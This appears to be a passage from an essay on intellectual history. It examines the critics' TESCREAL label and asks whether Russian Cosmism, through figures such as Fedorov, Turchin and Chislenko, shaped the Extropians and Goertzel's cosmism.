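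The C in TESCREAL is easy to mistake for Fedorov's teaching, partly because Torres connects the two. In *TESCREAL*, a reference-work entry, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s but gives it "roots in 20th-century eugenics and 19th-century Russian Cosmism". The date is about right for the Extropians, but the Russian root needs evidence beyond the acronym. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page about the paper, Gebru's institute, DAIR, has a different emphasis and traces the thinking behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

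The acronym caught on quickly. Several newspapers and websites had already used it by June 2023, when *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) introduced it to a wider audience. By then, the investor Marc Andreessen had also called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a time.

Critics doubt that the TESCREAL grouping explains much. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes it as a loosely connected set of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. The Extropians' history gives this doubt some support. More and Yudkowsky would both come under the label, but More opposes any pause in AI development and Yudkowsky wants to stop development altogether, so we can't use the label to predict what either will say about AGI.

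But the connections existed before Gebru and Torres wrote about them. In 2010 Goertzel listed cosmism with singularitarianism, Extropianism and transhumanism, and said the differences were mainly a matter for "future sociologists with too much time on their hands". He had been research director of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Natasha Vita-More designed the cover of his book. The grouping reasonably describes who knew whom, at least for the first four letters of TESCREAL, but it is much weaker evidence of where their ideas came from.

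### The best case for descent

An argument for descent should start with the people who could have carried the ideas, rather than with resemblances. Material on Fedorov was available in English when More was a student. Besides Young's introduction of 1979, Simakova mentions another full-length study from the late 1970s, by Stephen Lukashevich. As a philosopher interested in immortality, More might have looked for such books. Perry, who wrote for *Extropy*, had studied Fedorov by 1991. So it is quite possible that some of Fedorov's ideas came up in conversation among the early Extropians.

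Finding Fedorov would still have taken some luck. Young himself discovered him by accident in 1964, in a graduate course at Yale where students chose topics connected with Dostoevsky. They chose in alphabetical order, so Young went last, when only two topics were left.

Soviet science and Western cryonics also had at least one early contact. Perry reports that in 1971 Anatole Dolinoff of the Cryonics Society of France visited Vladimir Negovsky in Moscow. Negovsky, who had founded the first laboratory for reviving people after clinical death, told Dolinoff that the goal of cryonics interested him. Two years later he objected that only the very rich could afford it. Perry includes Negovsky among the cosmists because of his work, but found no significant writing by him on cosmism. The meeting is therefore poor evidence that cosmist philosophy reached the West.

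Russians on the list are a better possibility. Cosmism was influential in Russian philosophical discussion in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Dickinson College, and Soviet schools taught children to admire Tsiolkovsky. Alexander Chislenko, the émigré who helped to publicise Extro 3 and whose work Bostrom cited, could easily have known about the cosmists without looking for them, and could have told other members about them in person. But nobody has yet reported a message in which he discusses Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky's philosophy.

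The closest known personal link is between Goertzel and Valentin Turchin, a Soviet cyberneticist who had emigrated to the United States. They worked together in New Jersey in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and talked about immortality, AI and the philosophy of mathematics. Goertzel dedicated the *Manifesto* to Turchin and called Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science*, written in the 1960s, one of the most elegant statements of cosmist philosophy. He wrote that he had rarely met anyone "more Cosmist in their attitudes", but that the two had never explicitly discussed cosmism.
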